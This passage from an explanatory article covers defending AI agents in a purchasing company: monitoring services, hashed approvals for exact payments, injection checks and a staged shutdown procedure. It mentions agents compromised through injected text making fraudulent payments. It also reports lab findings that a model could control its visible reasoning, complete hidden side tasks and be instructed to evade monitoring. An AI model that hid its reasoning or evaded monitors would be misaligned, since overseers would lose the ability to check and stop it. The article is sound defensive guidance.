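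*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can list a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. These calls cause no errors and break no explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual enough to be worth checking.

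The purchasing fraud would be harder to find this way, because three ordinary calls and an $1,800 payment to a supplier look like normal activity. If the statistical layer doesn't flag the session, the slower analysis never runs on it. Shapira argues that a compromised agent produces no detectable anomaly, since agents normally read a lot of data and move quickly between systems. The inventory example shows that this claim is too strong, but it is a fair warning about attacks that need only a few calls. Google is working on letting customers add their own detectors, with both fixed rules and plain-language descriptions, and test them on past traffic. The payee rule would be a good detector to add.

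The service analyzes sessions separately and afterward to avoid slowing the agents down, so a payment may have left before the alert arrives. The company should run its few most important sequence rules in the program that carries out the calls, where they can block the payment, and leave the rest to later analysis.

Coverage is also limited to agents that run on Google's own platform, use the Python version of its Agent Development Kit and store their logs in the United States. Northway's agent would not be covered unless Northway signed up. The logs must include the full text of prompts and responses, so they will contain contract prices and need the same protection as the contracts. They will also contain any hostile text, which the language model in the slower analysis then reads, so that model should have no tools except one for reporting what it finds.

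A company also shouldn't rely too heavily on what an agent writes about its own reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. After tests in which it mostly instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI stresses the need for ways to check models besides reading their reasoning. A record of a payment the agent made, for example, doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

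Too many alerts are nearly as bad as none. Suppose the company runs 1,000 sessions a day, 1% of normal sessions set off an alert, and a real attack succeeds once every ten days. Staff would then see about 100 false alerts for every real one. Google's layers reduce this load, as do narrow rules about money and bank details.

### Approvals for one exact action

A person can stop an action that every automatic check has allowed, but only if they know what they are approving. Dana can't judge a payment from a prompt like "Allow the payments agent to continue?" The request should show the payee, the account number, the amount, the order and the source of each value. Ordinary software should take these details directly from the tool call.

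To tie Dana's approval to that one call, the program computes a hash of the details she saw and stores it with her name and an expiry time. Before paying, the accounting server hashes the call it has received and compares the two hashes. If an agent changes one digit of the account number after Dana clicks, the hashes don't match and the server refuses the payment. The server also marks the approval as used, so the agent can't pay twice with it. The hash has to cover the account number, because an approval of "the filter supplier" would remain valid if somebody later changed the account number in the supplier's record.

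Approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, comes partly from the number of requests. If the agents make 300 calls a day and Dana spends 20 seconds reviewing each, she spends 100 minutes a day, mostly on stock queries, and will soon stop reading them. If she has to approve only new payees, changed bank details and unusually large payments, she might get nine requests a day. Even at two minutes each, those take 18 minutes, which leaves her time to phone a supplier when something looks odd.

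The company can also test Dana's review by putting a harmless false request into her queue every few weeks, such as a payment to the dummy bank with a wrong account number. If she approves it, the company should cut the number of requests or show them more clearly before it blames her.

Software can make some of the routine decisions. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code. In this mode, one check looks for injected instructions in tool results and another blocks calls that appear dangerous, so an attacker has to get past both. These checks can make mistakes, so a payment to a new account should still wait for Dana's approval.

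### Stopping the system

When an alert turns out to be real, switching off the agent that caused it is tempting but not enough. Its sub-agents may still be running, and someone outside may hold a copy of its token. Shapira argues that security teams need to be able to stop a whole chain of agents immediately. The purchasing company should do so in this order:

1. **Block outward actions.** One switch in the program that carries out tool calls stops all emails, payments and messages to couriers. It takes effect at once, even if the company doesn't yet know which agent is compromised.
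2. **Revoke tokens.** Staff cancel the refresh tokens along with the access tokens. This also deals with copies that an attacker may be using from another machine, which the first switch can't reach.
3. **Halt the orchestrator and its sub-agents.** The orchestrator goes first so that it can't start replacements. The program should pause the agents without deleting them, since their contexts may hold the only copy of the hostile text.
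4. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, contexts, memory files and tool settings to a place that no agent can write to.
5. **Restore the system.** Staff repair the records, clean or roll back the memory and issue new tokens.

Revoking a token may not stop an agent everywhere at once, because some services check only the token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the authorization server that it is still valid. For those services, the company has to wait for the token to expire unless it can block the agent in some other way. At one action every ten seconds, an agent can take up to 360 more actions before a 60-minute token expires, but only 30 with a five-minute token. Three workers running in parallel at that rate can take 1,080 and 90.

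If an alert takes two minutes to appear and an employee needs ten more to read it and act, the agent will have taken 72 actions by then. The clearest sequence rules should therefore trigger the first step automatically. But if that step stopped all purchasing, an attacker could cause a shutdown by sending emails that set off the rule. The automatic block might instead cover only the affected task and its tokens, while a person decides whether to stop everything.

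Staff must still be able to repair the effects of the agents' actions after stopping the agents. A payment that the agents scheduled for Friday will still go out after they have stopped, so staff need a way to cancel it without the payments agent or its tokens. They also have to tell Northway about the stop, because a courier that has accepted a task over A2A may carry on with it. The company can cancel the task and reject further messages, but it can't stop a program on Northway's machines.

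Before reconnecting anything, the testers repeat the attack on the copy of the system to check that the repair stops it, then add the attack to the regular tests. The agents can start again with read-only access. Once staff have compared a day or two of the agents' work with the logs, the agents can send mail and schedule payments again. The company should practise the whole procedure on the copy and time it, since an employee who has never used the switch will probably need more than ten minutes to find it.
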